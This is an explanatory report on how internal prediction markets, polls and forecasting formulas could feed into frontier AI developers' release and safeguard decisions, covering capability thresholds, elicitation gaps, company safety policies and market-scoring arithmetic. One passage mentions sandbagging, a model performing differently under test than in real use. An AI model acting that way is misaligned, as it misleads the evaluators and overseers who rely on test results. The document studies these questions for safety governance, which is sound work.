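# Internal prediction markets and forecasting as inputs to AI safety decisions

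## Why test results do not settle a safety decision

A company runs an internal prediction market for its own staff, who trade contracts that pay out if a particular event happens, such as a product shipping by June. The price of a contract serves as an estimate of how likely the event is. Other methods collect and score people's probabilities without any trading. All of these methods are called structured forecasting. Companies that build advanced AI models could use them to decide whether to release a new model, add safeguards to it first, or wait, a decision they face several times a year.

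These companies already gather evidence for that decision. Before a release, they run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping a novice with a biological weapon. They also have safety frameworks, written policies that set out which capabilities require which safeguards and who decides. These frameworks center on capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which stronger safeguards become compulsory. Stelling, Murray and colleagues count twelve companies that have published such policies since the AI Seoul Summit of 2024 (*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025).

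People use a good deal of judgement to get from a test score to a safety decision, even when the written procedure seems to require only that they compare the score with a threshold and apply a rule. A forecast might help with that judgement.

### From test to decision

OpenAI assessed the hacking abilities of a model called Astra in the summer of 2026 under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Under the framework, a new model first goes through automated tests. OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" for each test in advance, a score which suggests that the model may have reached a capability threshold. Staff report the scores, along with anything that should affect their interpretation, to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. The group can decide that the model has or has not crossed the capability threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as experts probing the model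 by hand or a laboratory study by outsiders. The group weighs the scores alongside other evidence, including how sound the tests were, so the scores alone do not determine its conclusion.

OpenAI first announced that Astra might meet its Critical threshold in cybersecurity. A model meets this threshold if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human guidance. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* that, after further evaluations, it believed Astra did meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so. Between the two announcements, OpenAI had test results but had not decided whether Astra met the threshold.

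When a model crosses a threshold, staff write a second report, on safeguards. It covers how the harm could occur, the measures against each route to harm, how well those measures work and the risk that remains. The Safety Advisory Group then recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further or strengthening them. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the group's participation. The board can reverse that decision. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, says the board's Safety and Security Committee "supposedly" has an effective right of approval, which would include the power to halt a release.

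OpenAI is changing its safety rules. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. By August, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, was reporting a rewrite. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, also covered a Financial Times report, which OpenAI disputes, that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It said it was still working on a framework to codify this. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and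 another before public release. The Safety Advisory Group "may" take part in these decisions, and the board committee may oversee them.

Anthropic's main document for senior decision-makers is a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months and which covers all its public models and some internal ones. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version), internal experts draft the report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and how to proceed with development and release. They share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's governance. If the case for going ahead rests heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway, the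 board and the trust must both approve the decision. If a new public model is significantly more capable than those already analysed, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis of it between reports.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original 2023 policy relied on tests specified in advance and included a commitment to pause if safeguards were not ready. In October 2024, the company replaced the fixed tests with a requirement that staff make an affirmative case that a model is far enough from each threshold. It explained that fixed tests could miss emerging risks or be stricter than the real concern warranted, and that the most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance.

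The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework leaves approval to the company's governance bodies rather than to a single named officer. Outsiders often have trouble finding out who makes the final decision. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against risk-management practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the scores ranged from 8 to 34 per cent. Most companies use phrases like "may consider" for serious steps such as a pause, and leave it unclear who holds a veto. The scores are based on the documents, so a company's actual practice could be better or worse.

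### What a score leaves open

A model that solves 30 per cent of the tasks in a hacking test might solve 50 per cent with better prompts, more tools or a little further training. The difference between what a model did in a test and what it could do with such help is called the elicitation gap, and nobody knows its size when the decision is made. OpenAI tries to narrow the gap by testing at the most capable settings, with the best available supporting software and a version of the model that hardly ever refuses. It still treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what users may later get out of the model. OpenAI also studies sandbagging, where a model performs differently under test than in real use, and lists assuming a cautious upper bound as one response.

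Anthropic once handled the problem with a fixed "6×" buffer between the models it tested and the threshold. It dropped the number in 2024 because the science of evaluation could not support a confident figure, and asked its staff for informal estimates, a kind of forecast, of what further research would add.

Test tasks also differ from the crimes they stand in for. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from cybersecurity. Evaluators want to know whether a model can discover new security flaws, so they give it code that contains a flaw, and the model succeeds if it uses the flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text. If this flaw was in the training data, the model may reproduce the solution from memory. If someone has described the flaw online, the model can look it up. The evaluators could cut off internet access, but real attackers have it,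 so the test would then be less like a real attack.

In biology the distance is greater, since no one can ethically run the real task. The quantity of interest there is uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with an AI model than without it. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose to measure it as a ratio:

U = performance of people with the model ÷ performance of people without it

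If unaided novices complete 10 per cent of the steps in a protocol and assisted novices complete 50 per cent, U, the ratio of assisted to unaided completion, is 5. If unaided novices complete none and assisted novices complete some, U is infinite, which the researchers would treat as a reason for the closest scrutiny. A proper trial compares people using ordinary tools such as web search, the model working alone, and people working with the model. It also needs safe stand-in tasks, and success on those does not reliably predict success on the dangerous ones. Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed existing uplift studies, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and found samples that were too small, missing control conditions, and methods too different to compare.

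Success or failure on a test may be weak evidence of whether a model is dangerous. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, raised this problem in a call for research proposals in early 2025, using the example of Cybench, a set of security competition problems, the hardest of which take people days. Cybench measures a precursor of catastrophic hacking ability, but a high score is weak evidence of danger because the test doesn't directly measure whether a model can discover the rarest and most valuable flaws. A low score is also weak evidence of safety because of the elicitation gap, the difference between what a model does in testing and what it is capable of.

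Gekker and colleagues point out that if an evaluation misses a real danger, the developer may release a harmful model, and that if it is too strict, the developer restricts a useful model unnecessarily and people stop trusting the test. Vaccaro and colleagues consider missing a danger the worse mistake. They want uplift trials large enough to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety, such as a fivefold uplift. They also would not count a finding of no significant difference as evidence of safety unless the trial shows that the effect lies within bounds stated beforehand.

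Some tests are saturated, meaning that new models all score too close to the top for the results to distinguish them. While models failed such a test, their failure offered some reassurance. Once every new model passes, the developer loses that reassurance but still has no proof of danger. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy expected this to happen with LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks on which a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had matched or beaten human performance in two of five categories. Models have improved a great deal since then.

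### The basic terms of forecasting

Informed staff could give numerical estimates for most of these uncertainties. For example, a company could ask them, "Will the new model solve at least half of the tasks in our hacking test by 1 March?"

In a prediction market, staff buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if the answer is yes. A price of 30 cents corresponds to a probability of about 30 per cent. In a prediction poll, people state probabilities directly instead of trading. A formula combines their answers, and each person is later scored for accuracy. If five engineers answer 20, 25, 30, 40 and 60 per cent, a simple average gives 35 per cent. Resolving a question means settling it once the outcome is known. If the evaluation team reports on 20 February that the model solved 54 per cent of the tasks, the question resolves as yes.

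Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A well-calibrated forecaster who says "30 per cent" on twenty occasions will see the event about six times. The Brier score is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0, so lower is better. In the example, the engineer who said 60 per cent scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16, and the one who said 20 per cent scores (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. A forecast of 50 per cent always scores 0.25.

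A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without helping to tell one model from another. For example, someone who knows that models pass 30 per cent of such tests can simply answer "30 per cent" each time. An average Brier score over many questions favours forecasters who can tell the models apart.

For safety questions, resolution is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. Gekker and colleagues ask that capability thresholds be easy to resolve, so that experts who look at the same results agree on whether a model has crossed them. Actual thresholds are looser. OpenAI's High threshold for biology depends on whether a model gives novices "meaningful" help, relative to the tools available in 2021. One way for a model to cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is for the company to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress, so deciding whether the model has crossed it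 may itself involve a forecast. Anthropic conceded in July 2026 that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A question such as "Will Astra reach the Critical level?" would in practice be resolved by OpenAI's own announcement. Staff who answered it would be predicting their colleagues' conclusion, which may differ from what the model can do.

### Four kinds of question a company could forecast

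| Subject of the forecast | Example | What resolves it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| The result of a test not yet run | Will the model solve at least half of the hacking tasks? | The score | Days or weeks |
| What more elicitation would show | Would a month of extra work on prompts and tools add 15 points? | A second round of testing | Weeks or months, if anyone does the work |
| The harm that follows if the capability is real | If we release the model as it is, will someone use it within a year in an attack that costs over $1 billion? | An attack that investigators can trace to the model | A year or more, possibly never |
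| Whether a safeguard will be ready and work | Will the misuse filter be running by 1 May, and will hired testers fail to break it in two weeks? | The launch date and the testers' report | Weeks; much longer for real attackers |

Test results are the easiest subject for forecasting questions because they resolve quickly and in numbers, so staff soon build up a record of accuracy. A forecast saves little when the test takes an afternoon, but it is more useful when the test is a months-long trial with human subjects. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using a regression to predict uplift from a model's scores on cheap public tests, and keeping human trials for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift exceeds a set limit. They offer this as a first step and have not yet shown that it works.

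A forecasting question about elicitation has to specify a budget and a date. If a second team raises the model's score by 15 points, the first test understated the model's ability by at least that much. If the second team finds no improvement, that shows only that it didn't find one with that amount of effort, and a user may still do better after release.

Forecasts of harm matter most to the decision and are the hardest to score. The company may add safeguards after reading the forecast, and then nobody observes what the unprotected model would have done. Investigators may fail to connect an attack with the model that assisted it. Catastrophes are also rare, so scores barely distinguish between forecasters who disagree widely about them. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophe this year at 0.1 per cent and another puts it at 1 per cent. If no catastrophe occurs, their Brier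 scores are 0.000001 and 0.0001. That difference would be negligible when averaged with scores on ordinary questions, although the second forecaster thinks the expected damage is ten times as large. For such questions a company has to model how the harm would come about, and it can score only the steps whose outcomes become known.

Questions about safeguards vary in how quickly they can be resolved. OpenAI starts work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, so an early estimate of whether they will be ready in time would be useful. Some measures of whether a safeguard works are also available quickly, such as how much effort hired attackers need to break it or how long engineers take to close a known loophole. Performance against real attackers is harder to judge because they adapt. Anthropic gives this as its reason for offering no guarantees about its protections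 against chemical and biological misuse. A known breach would resolve the question immediately, but a year without one could mean that the safeguard held, that no serious attacker tried it, or that someone got through unnoticed.

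## How AI developers already use forecasts

In October 2024 Anthropic began asking its staff to forecast how a model's test results might change in the months after testing. It had published three such forecasts earlier that year, and one of its employees had announced an internal prediction market. Other developers have disclosed much less about their internal use of forecasts, so most of the evidence comes from Anthropic.

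### Anthropic's forecasting step

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required comprehensive testing of any model that was "notably more capable" than the last model tested this way. A model qualified if its effective compute had grown fourfold, meaning it performed on relevant tasks as if Anthropic had trained it with four times as much computing power. It also qualified once six months of improvements in prompting, tools and fine-tuning had built up.

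To keep its existing safeguards, Anthropic then had to show that the model was unlikely to reach any capability threshold unless widely accessible techniques improved surprisingly fast. This required a forecast, because a thief might steal the model in the months after testing and improve it, or a customer might improve it with Anthropic's own fine-tuning products. Anthropic wanted a safety margin for both possibilities and admitted that their effects were very difficult to estimate.

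Staff had to identify the most likely and most serious routes to harm, run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, and show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not get useful results from it. Finally, they had to make "informal forecasts about the likelihood that further training and elicitation will improve test results" before the next expected round of comprehensive testing. According to a footnote, they were to estimate how far widely available elicitation techniques might improve and how the model would perform on the same tasks when the next round began.

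Performance on the same tasks makes a good forecasting question because the tasks are fixed, the answer is a number, and the question can be resolved within months by rerunning the old tests. Progress in elicitation is harder to measure, and Anthropic counted it in calendar months because it had nothing better.

The step falls short of structured forecasting. It does not specify who makes the forecasts, whether the forecasts must include probabilities, whether anyone scores them later, or at what probability a model fails. Anthropic wrote that it would try to improve the forecasts "so that they can be relied upon for risk judgments", which implies that in May 2025 they were not yet good enough for that.

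A forecast could still have changed a decision under this version of the policy. If a model was just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were in place. A forecast that the next round of training would probably take the model past the threshold would have been a good reason to do so, though the policy left that decision to the officer.

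Forecasts also affect when work on safeguards has to start. Anthropic aimed to have stronger security in place, or nearly so, by the time its models could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. At Manifest, a conference run by the prediction market Manifold, Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann explained that if a dangerous capability is two years away and its safeguards will take three, a responsible developer has to wait a year before deploying the model (Mann, 2024, *Manifest Speech 2024*).

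Mann's example uses a single date for each event, which hides some of the risk. Suppose the capability is equally likely to arrive after one, two or three years, and the safeguards are independently equally likely to take two or three. The average dates are then only six months apart, but the capability has a 50 per cent chance of arriving before the safeguards are ready.

### The Claude 3 estimates

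Anthropic's best-known forecasts concern Claude 3, a model family released in 2024. At the time, the company tested whether its models had crossed "yellow lines", warning levels set below the capabilities that would require stronger safeguards. If a model crossed one, Anthropic had to pause training and deployment until it had put those safeguards in place or shown with new tests that the model was still below the dangerous level. A model crossed the yellow line for autonomous replication, the ability to copy itself and keep operating without human help, if it succeeded on half of a set of tasks.

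Claude 3 did not reach that line. Staff then estimated what would happen with three more months of work on elicitation and no additional pretraining (the initial large-scale stage of training). They gave the model about a 30 per cent chance of crossing the autonomy line, a 30 per cent chance of crossing at least one of the lines for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a 5 per cent chance of crossing the line for hacking. Anthropic called this a rough attempt to quantify the elicitation gap.

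These are useful numbers for a decision-maker, because they express the gap as a chance of crossing a line that has consequences. They leave out the chance that the model would cross any line at all. If the three events were independent, that chance would be:

1 − (0.70 × 0.70 × 0.95) ≈ 53 per cent

The probability of at least one crossing could be as low as 30 per cent if the same improvements in elicitation drove all three results, or as high as 65 per cent if no two crossings happened together. A company that must pause after a single crossing needs this probability, and it can't calculate it from the separate estimates without knowing how the risks are related.

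The forecasters may also have been answering different questions. The published estimates referred to the warning lines then in force. An Anthropic employee who contributed to the estimates later explained in an online discussion that they had been thinking of the lines the company would develop for its next round of tests, while colleagues may have had the existing ones in mind. Averaging answers to different questions produces a figure that doesn't correspond to any one of them. The employee also thought readers were putting too much confidence in the 30 per cent figure.

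Mann repeated both 30 per cent estimates to a wider audience in his speech. He gave the condition as additional fine-tuning and better prompting but left out the three-month limit, and a forecast without a deadline can never resolve as no.

In October 2024, Anthropic also replaced its autonomy threshold with a checkpoint that leads to more testing and faster preparation of safeguards, but does not automatically require stronger ones. It had concluded that the level of autonomy it first considered would not need stronger safeguards, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Even a perfectly accurate forecast of the autonomy test would therefore have predicted something the company later considered less dangerous than it first thought.

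In the same online discussion, someone asked what probability of crossing a warning line would lead Anthropic to act as if the model had already crossed it. The employee replied that it was reasonable to continue almost regardless of the probability, because the warning lines already included a safety buffer and a pause would interrupt other projects and take people away from work on safeguards and better tests. The employee also warned that tying a pause to the estimates could badly distort them. The estimates were meant to guide research. A high estimate suggested that Anthropic should build harder tests or study elicitation more closely, and a promising new technique would be a reason to repeat the tests early.

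The worry about distortion is serious. If a forecast above 40 per cent would halt a colleague's project, a forecaster has a reason to say 35. The argument from the buffer is weaker, because it depends on the buffer being large enough to cover whatever further elicitation would add. About five months after this exchange, Anthropic dropped its fixed sixfold buffer and, in the same revision, introduced the informal forecasts, which then had to provide part of the safety margin the buffer had provided.

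The forecasts also had to cover a longer period. The same revision doubled the interval for elicitation improvements from three months to six, because the shorter cycle had forced teams to prioritize frequent tests over better ones. Six months leaves more time for an unexpected technique to appear, so a forecast made at the start is likely to be less certain.

### Forecasts in Anthropic's current policy

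Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, no longer has a forecasting step. Anthropic probably removed it in the comprehensive rewrite of February 2026, since the change log entries for the four later versions do not mention its removal. The company's Risk Reports must include plans for monitoring and reducing risk, but they need not include the probability that a model's test results will rise before the next report.

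Several of the policy's central judgements still depend on predictions. The hardest of these is about automated AI research. Version 2.2 had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. In the current version, the threshold is crossed if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably include the automation of research.

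Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration as a doubling of the rate of progress, which means achieving in one year what would otherwise take two. Suppose that computing power normally grows threefold in a year and that algorithms become three times as efficient. Together these give a ninefold increase in effective compute. A doubled rate would give two years' worth of growth in one:

9 × 9 = 81

Anthropic must compare the new rate, observed or expected, with both the rate it would have expected without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. It must also judge that automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling and that the trend would likely lead to further acceleration.

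Once researchers use AI every day, no one can observe the first baseline, which is how quickly the field would have moved without the tools. The company has to estimate it, and experts could reasonably disagree widely about the answer. Asking staff how much faster they work would not settle it because, as Anthropic points out, doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress, since more research effort may bring diminishing returns. A survey would need separate questions on individual speed, team output and the overall pace of improvement, and only the last matches the threshold.

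The July revision narrowed the required prediction. Suppose progress would have slowed by half without AI tools but has stayed constant because of them. The tools have then doubled the rate from what it would have been, but Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, reasoning that the trend might continue if other factors keep slowing progress. The threshold is meant to capture the start of a process in which AI speeds up its own development, so predicting where the trend will go matters more than measuring how much the tools help today.

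Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" if it crosses the research threshold. A Risk Report on such a model must go to an outside reviewer if the public version omits important information. Anthropic's commitments about its competitors use the same definition.

One of those commitments applies when Anthropic has or is about to have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. In that case, Anthropic will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Someone therefore has to forecast what competitors will do. The policy doesn't define "soon" or specify how confident the company has to be.

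Suppose Anthropic's staff put a 70 per cent chance on no rival reaching this level within six months. Even if that forecast were well founded, it might fall short of "clear evidence", and the commitment to delay would then not apply. Greater uncertainty about competitors makes this commitment less likely to apply. Anthropic accepts that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of these situations has arisen, and says it might pause in other circumstances too. With a numerical forecast, the board could at least see how far the evidence was from meeting the standard.

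Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, its published list of safety goals, comes closer to something outsiders could score. The company describes the goals as ambitious but achievable and says it will openly grade its progress on them. However, these are goals rather than forecasts, so if Anthropic misses one, outsiders cannot tell whether it misjudged the difficulty or deliberately set a target it expected to miss half the time. Attaching a probability to each goal at the outset would let them tell the difference.

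### Anthropic's internal market

Keri Warr, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, announced at Manifest in 2024 that the company had launched an internal prediction market with a "focus on decision-makers". Schwarz, who had built an internal market at Google, reported the announcement in a November 2024 article, *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google*. No later public account of Anthropic's market seems to exist. Mann spoke at the same conference about forecasting and the company's safety policy but did not mention the market.

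Almost everything about Anthropic's market that would help another developer is unknown, including what the questions were, how many people traded, how accurate the prices were and whether it is still running. It is also unclear whether the market covered safety. The announcement is evidence that Anthropic thought the idea was worth trying and had considered who would use the results. Considering the users matters because, as Schwarz admits, the questions in Google's contest on large language models were mostly about Google's own progress, when its executives would have wanted forecasts about competitors.

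A market on safety questions would also have to follow Anthropic's rules on sharing information. Until July 2026, the company promised to share its full Risk Reports with all staff who had regular clearance. It now promises the full version to at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted one to the rest, because some details that matter to the risk assessment are too sensitive to share widely.

If everyone could trade, many participants would lack some of the relevant evidence. Better-informed employees could correct the price, but a sudden price change might then reveal some of the information the company had restricted. Limiting the market to people with full access would avoid this, but it would exclude colleagues who may have learned something useful from working with the model.

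### The EU Code of Practice

Developers that sign the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* agree to write a safety framework that includes a forecast of future capabilities. Measure 1.1 of the code's safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires them to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached so far. They may draw on forecasts pooled with other companies.

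The European estimate is about when a more dangerous model will arrive, and it is mainly useful for planning. Anthropic's earlier policy instead required staff to predict how an existing model would do in the next round of tests, which bears directly on whether that model's current safeguards are enough.

For example, a developer might give its models a 20 per cent chance of entering the next tier within six months and a 50 per cent chance of entering it within twelve. If the safeguards take nine months to build and the developer starts in three months, it would be accepting a 50 per cent chance that its models enter the tier before the safeguards are ready. Starting immediately would reduce that chance to between 20 and 50 per cent. If that is still too high, the developer has to build the safeguards faster or be prepared to hold the model back.

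Pooling such estimates across companies could improve them. Each company knows its own training plans but has only a partial view of the techniques others are developing, and a combined forecast would draw on more of this knowledge. It would also show if one developer's estimate was much later than everyone else's. But companies define their capability thresholds differently, so they would first need to agree on a common level to forecast. They would also have to contribute without revealing when their next models will be ready, which is among the information they most want to keep from each other.

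Signatories discussed the measure on 27 March 2026. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), which summarises their meeting on 17 July, does not mention pooled forecasts. At that meeting, the EU AI Office, which oversees the code, explained how developers could analyse the use of their models after release to inform their risk assessments. Such data could also help resolve forecasts of how people will use a model, which pre-release tests cannot show.

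The July meeting also dealt with "marginal-risk" clauses, under which a developer may consider going ahead because competitors are deploying potentially unsafe systems. CADE reports that the AI Office wanted companies to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. When Anthropic uses such an argument to justify continuing despite high risk across the industry, its Risk Report must set out what it knows about how its current and future models, and its protections, compare with those of its competitors. Comparing future models requires a forecast, and a company that wants to release its own model has an interest in predicting that others will soon release something just as dangerous.

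## How a market, a poll or an AI system produces a probability

Anthropic's earlier safety policy called for staff to forecast future test results but gave no method for combining their differing opinions into one number. A company could let staff trade in a market until they settle on a price, poll them and combine their probabilities with a formula, or use an AI system to produce a probability. An example question is "Will this model pass the autonomy test by 1 March?", where passing means completing at least half of the tasks. A pass would be a warning that the model might need stronger safeguards.

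### Why a small market needs a market maker

Large exchanges match each buyer with a seller, a system economists call a continuous double auction. Suppose a contract that pays $1 for a pass costs 20 cents, and an engineer thinks the chance of a pass is 35 per cent. She wants to buy, but she can do so only if a colleague wants to sell. There is usually a seller among thousands of traders, but there may not be one among thirty.

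*Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) describes the extreme case, in which one person knows something about an event and everyone else is aware of knowing nothing about it. Suppose the engineer has watched the model complete several of the test tasks in an informal run. Colleagues who know this will expect to lose money by selling to her, so they refuse, and the price never reflects what she saw. *Designing Markets for Prediction* (Chen and Pennock, 2010) explains that, more generally, when one trader's gain is another's loss, a rational trader should be suspicious of anyone willing to trade, since that person probably knows something the trader doesn't.

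An automated market maker is a program that always offers to buy or sell, at a price it calculates from the trades so far. Staff can therefore trade without finding a colleague to take the other side. The company funds the program and expects to lose some money to well-informed staff, in effect paying them for what they know. The money can be real, but companies typically use play money to avoid legal complications, according to Collins in *Prediction markets*.

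### Hanson's logarithmic rule

By 2010, most prediction markets with an automated market maker used a formula that Hanson had proposed, the logarithmic market scoring rule. For a question with two possible answers, the formula is:

C = b ln(e^(q1/b) + e^(q2/b))

Here q1 is the number of "yes" shares that traders hold, q2 is the number of "no" shares, and each share pays $1 if its answer turns out to be right. The sponsor chooses b, which controls how strongly the price reacts to trades. Anyone who wants to buy shares pays the difference between C after the purchase and C before it. The current price of a "yes" share is:

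p = e^(q1/b) ÷ (e^(q1/b) + e^(q2/b))

Suppose b is 100 and the price is 20 cents. The engineer wants to move it to 35 cents. Rearranging the price formula shows how far "yes" shares must lag behind "no" shares at any given price:

q1 − q2 = b ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

At 20 cents the difference is −138.6 and at 35 cents it is −61.9, so she has to buy about 76.7 "yes" shares. Putting these numbers into C gives a cost of 100 × ln(0.80 ÷ 0.65), or about $20.80. She pays about 27 cents a share on average, because the price rises as she buys. If the model passes, she makes about $56 in profit. If it fails, she loses the $20.80.

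Given her belief of 35 per cent, the trade has an expected profit of about $6. She expects to earn the most by stopping when the price matches her belief, so she has no reason to exaggerate it. Pushing the price on to 50 cents would mean buying another 61.9 shares for $26.2, but she thinks those shares are worth only 0.35 × 61.9, or $21.7.

Hanson designed the rule as a chain of scored forecasts. Each person who changes the probability receives the score for the new forecast and pays the score for the old one. A forecast's score is b times the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. The engineer's net payment is therefore 100 × ln(0.35 ÷ 0.20), or $56, if the model passes, and 100 × ln(0.65 ÷ 0.80), or −$20.8, if it fails, the same amounts she gets by trading shares. If she is the only participant, the market works like a contract that pays one expert according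 to the accuracy of her forecast.

Each person pays off the one before, so the scores in the middle of the chain cancel out, and the sponsor's loss depends only on the first and last probabilities, however many people trade. If the market opens at 50 per cent, the sponsor can lose at most 100 × ln(1 ÷ 0.5) = 100 ln 2, or about $69.3, which happens if traders end up certain of the right answer. If the final price is 35 cents and the model fails, the sponsor loses only $26.2. If the model passes, the sponsor gains $35.7, because the traders moved the price in the wrong direction.

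*Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) shows that a sponsor minimises its expected loss by opening the market at the probability it already believes. If the safety team thinks the model has a 20 per cent chance of passing and opens there, its expected loss is at most $50. In the worst case, the model passes, traders foresaw it, and the company pays $160.90.

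Chen and Pennock call the choice of b "more art than science". With b at 20, the engineer could move the price from 20 to 35 cents for about $4, so a single careless trade could distort it. With a very large b, nobody could afford to move the price much. In the forecasting tournament described below, the organisers set b at 250 for every question, so buying 100 shares moved the price from 50 cents to just under 60. *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats b as what the sponsor pays for information and recommends a higher value for more important questions. A company could then commit more money to a question about the autonomy test than to one about a product's launch date.

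Chen and Pennock point out that the rule rewards honesty from someone who trades once, but that a person who can trade repeatedly might bluff, moving the price the wrong way and then profiting from the colleagues who follow. Collins mentions that traders in the markets at Ford and at an unnamed company may have stayed too close to the opening price. A price also depends on how much each person can spend and how much risk they are willing to take, so it isn't exactly an average of their beliefs.

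The logarithmic rule lets one market cover combinations of events. Anthropic's separate estimates for Claude 3 did not give the probability that the model would cross at least one of three warning lines. A market in all eight combinations of crossing and not crossing would supply it. If the probability of crossing each line started at 50 per cent, the sponsor could lose up to $207.9 with either three separate markets (3 × $69.3) or the combined market (100 ln 8). Hanson shows that someone could also bet on whether the model would cross one line if it crossed another, without changing the probability that it would cross the second. Eight combinations are manageable, but ten events produce 1,024, and staff would need software that let them bet on a simple statement without seeing the full list.

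### Evidence for the market maker

The best test of the logarithmic rule comes from a geopolitical forecasting tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran from 2011 to 2015. The organisers of one team, the Good Judgment Project, randomly assigned 664 people to a market where participants traded with each other and 679 to one with Hanson's market maker (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024, *Crowd prediction systems*). Both groups forecast the same 147 questions.

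The market maker's average Brier score was 0.211, 14 per cent better than the ordinary market's 0.245. These scores add up the squared errors on every possible answer, so on a yes-or-no question they are twice the Brier scores defined earlier.

The difference was largest soon after a question opened and on questions with few traders. When a question attracted well over 100 people, the two markets were about equally accurate. The difference was only weakly related to the number of traders, and people chose which questions to trade on, so other features of the unpopular questions may explain part of the relationship. Still, half of the questions had at least 74 traders in the market-maker group. A company of 200 would be unlikely to get that many people trading on an autonomy test, so it would usually be in the range where the ordinary market did badly.

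### Combining stated probabilities

A prediction poll needs no trading partners, but the company has to choose a formula for combining the answers. Suppose three engineers say 10, 20 and 40 per cent. The simple average is 23.3 per cent. A common alternative is the geometric mean of the odds, where the odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

- 10 per cent: 0.10 ÷ 0.90 = 0.111
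- 20 per cent: 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.250
- 40 per cent: 0.40 ÷ 0.60 = 0.667

Multiplying the three and taking the cube root gives 0.265. Converting back, 0.265 ÷ 1.265 is about 21 per cent.

The two methods differ more when someone gives an extreme answer. If the first engineer said 0.1 per cent instead of 10, the simple average would be about 20 per cent but the geometric mean would fall to about 5 per cent. That drop is justified if she has good reasons for her answer, but not if she just meant "very unlikely". An answer of 0 would make the geometric mean 0 whatever the others thought, so a company using it should limit answers to a range such as 1 to 99 per cent.

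No formula for combining opinions has every property one might want. Hanson (2003) gives an example with two conditions that seem reasonable. If every forecaster considers two events independent, they should be independent in the combined forecast. The result should also be the same whether forecasters take new information into account before or after the company combines their forecasts. The only formulas that meet both conditions copy one person's forecast.

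A combined forecast is often too cautious, so some researchers push it away from 50 per cent, which they call extremising. Atanasov and colleagues use this formula, where p is the combined probability and a is an exponent greater than 1:

p̂ = p^a ÷ (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

With an exponent of 1.5, the engineers' 21 per cent becomes about 12 per cent. With 1.32 it becomes about 15 per cent.

Extremising makes sense if people have different evidence that points the same way. Suppose three engineers start at 50 per cent, and each then runs a separate experiment that lowers their estimate to 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4. If the experiments are independent, someone who saw all three should reach odds of 1 to 64, or about 1.5 per cent. The average of their estimates would still be 20 per cent. But if all three engineers had instead read the same test report, they would have only one piece of evidence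 between them, and 20 per cent would be right.

Whether extremising helps also depends on the probability the forecasters started from. Suppose models of this size pass the test 10 per cent of the time, and three engineers each see a different independent experiment that raises their estimate from 10 to 20 per cent. The combined evidence should raise the estimate to about 56 per cent. The formula would lower the engineers' 20 per cent to 11 per cent, because it pushes any figure below 50 per cent towards zero. A company shouldn't extremise automatically when forecasting rare but serious outcomes, where a safety team most needs to notice new warning signs.

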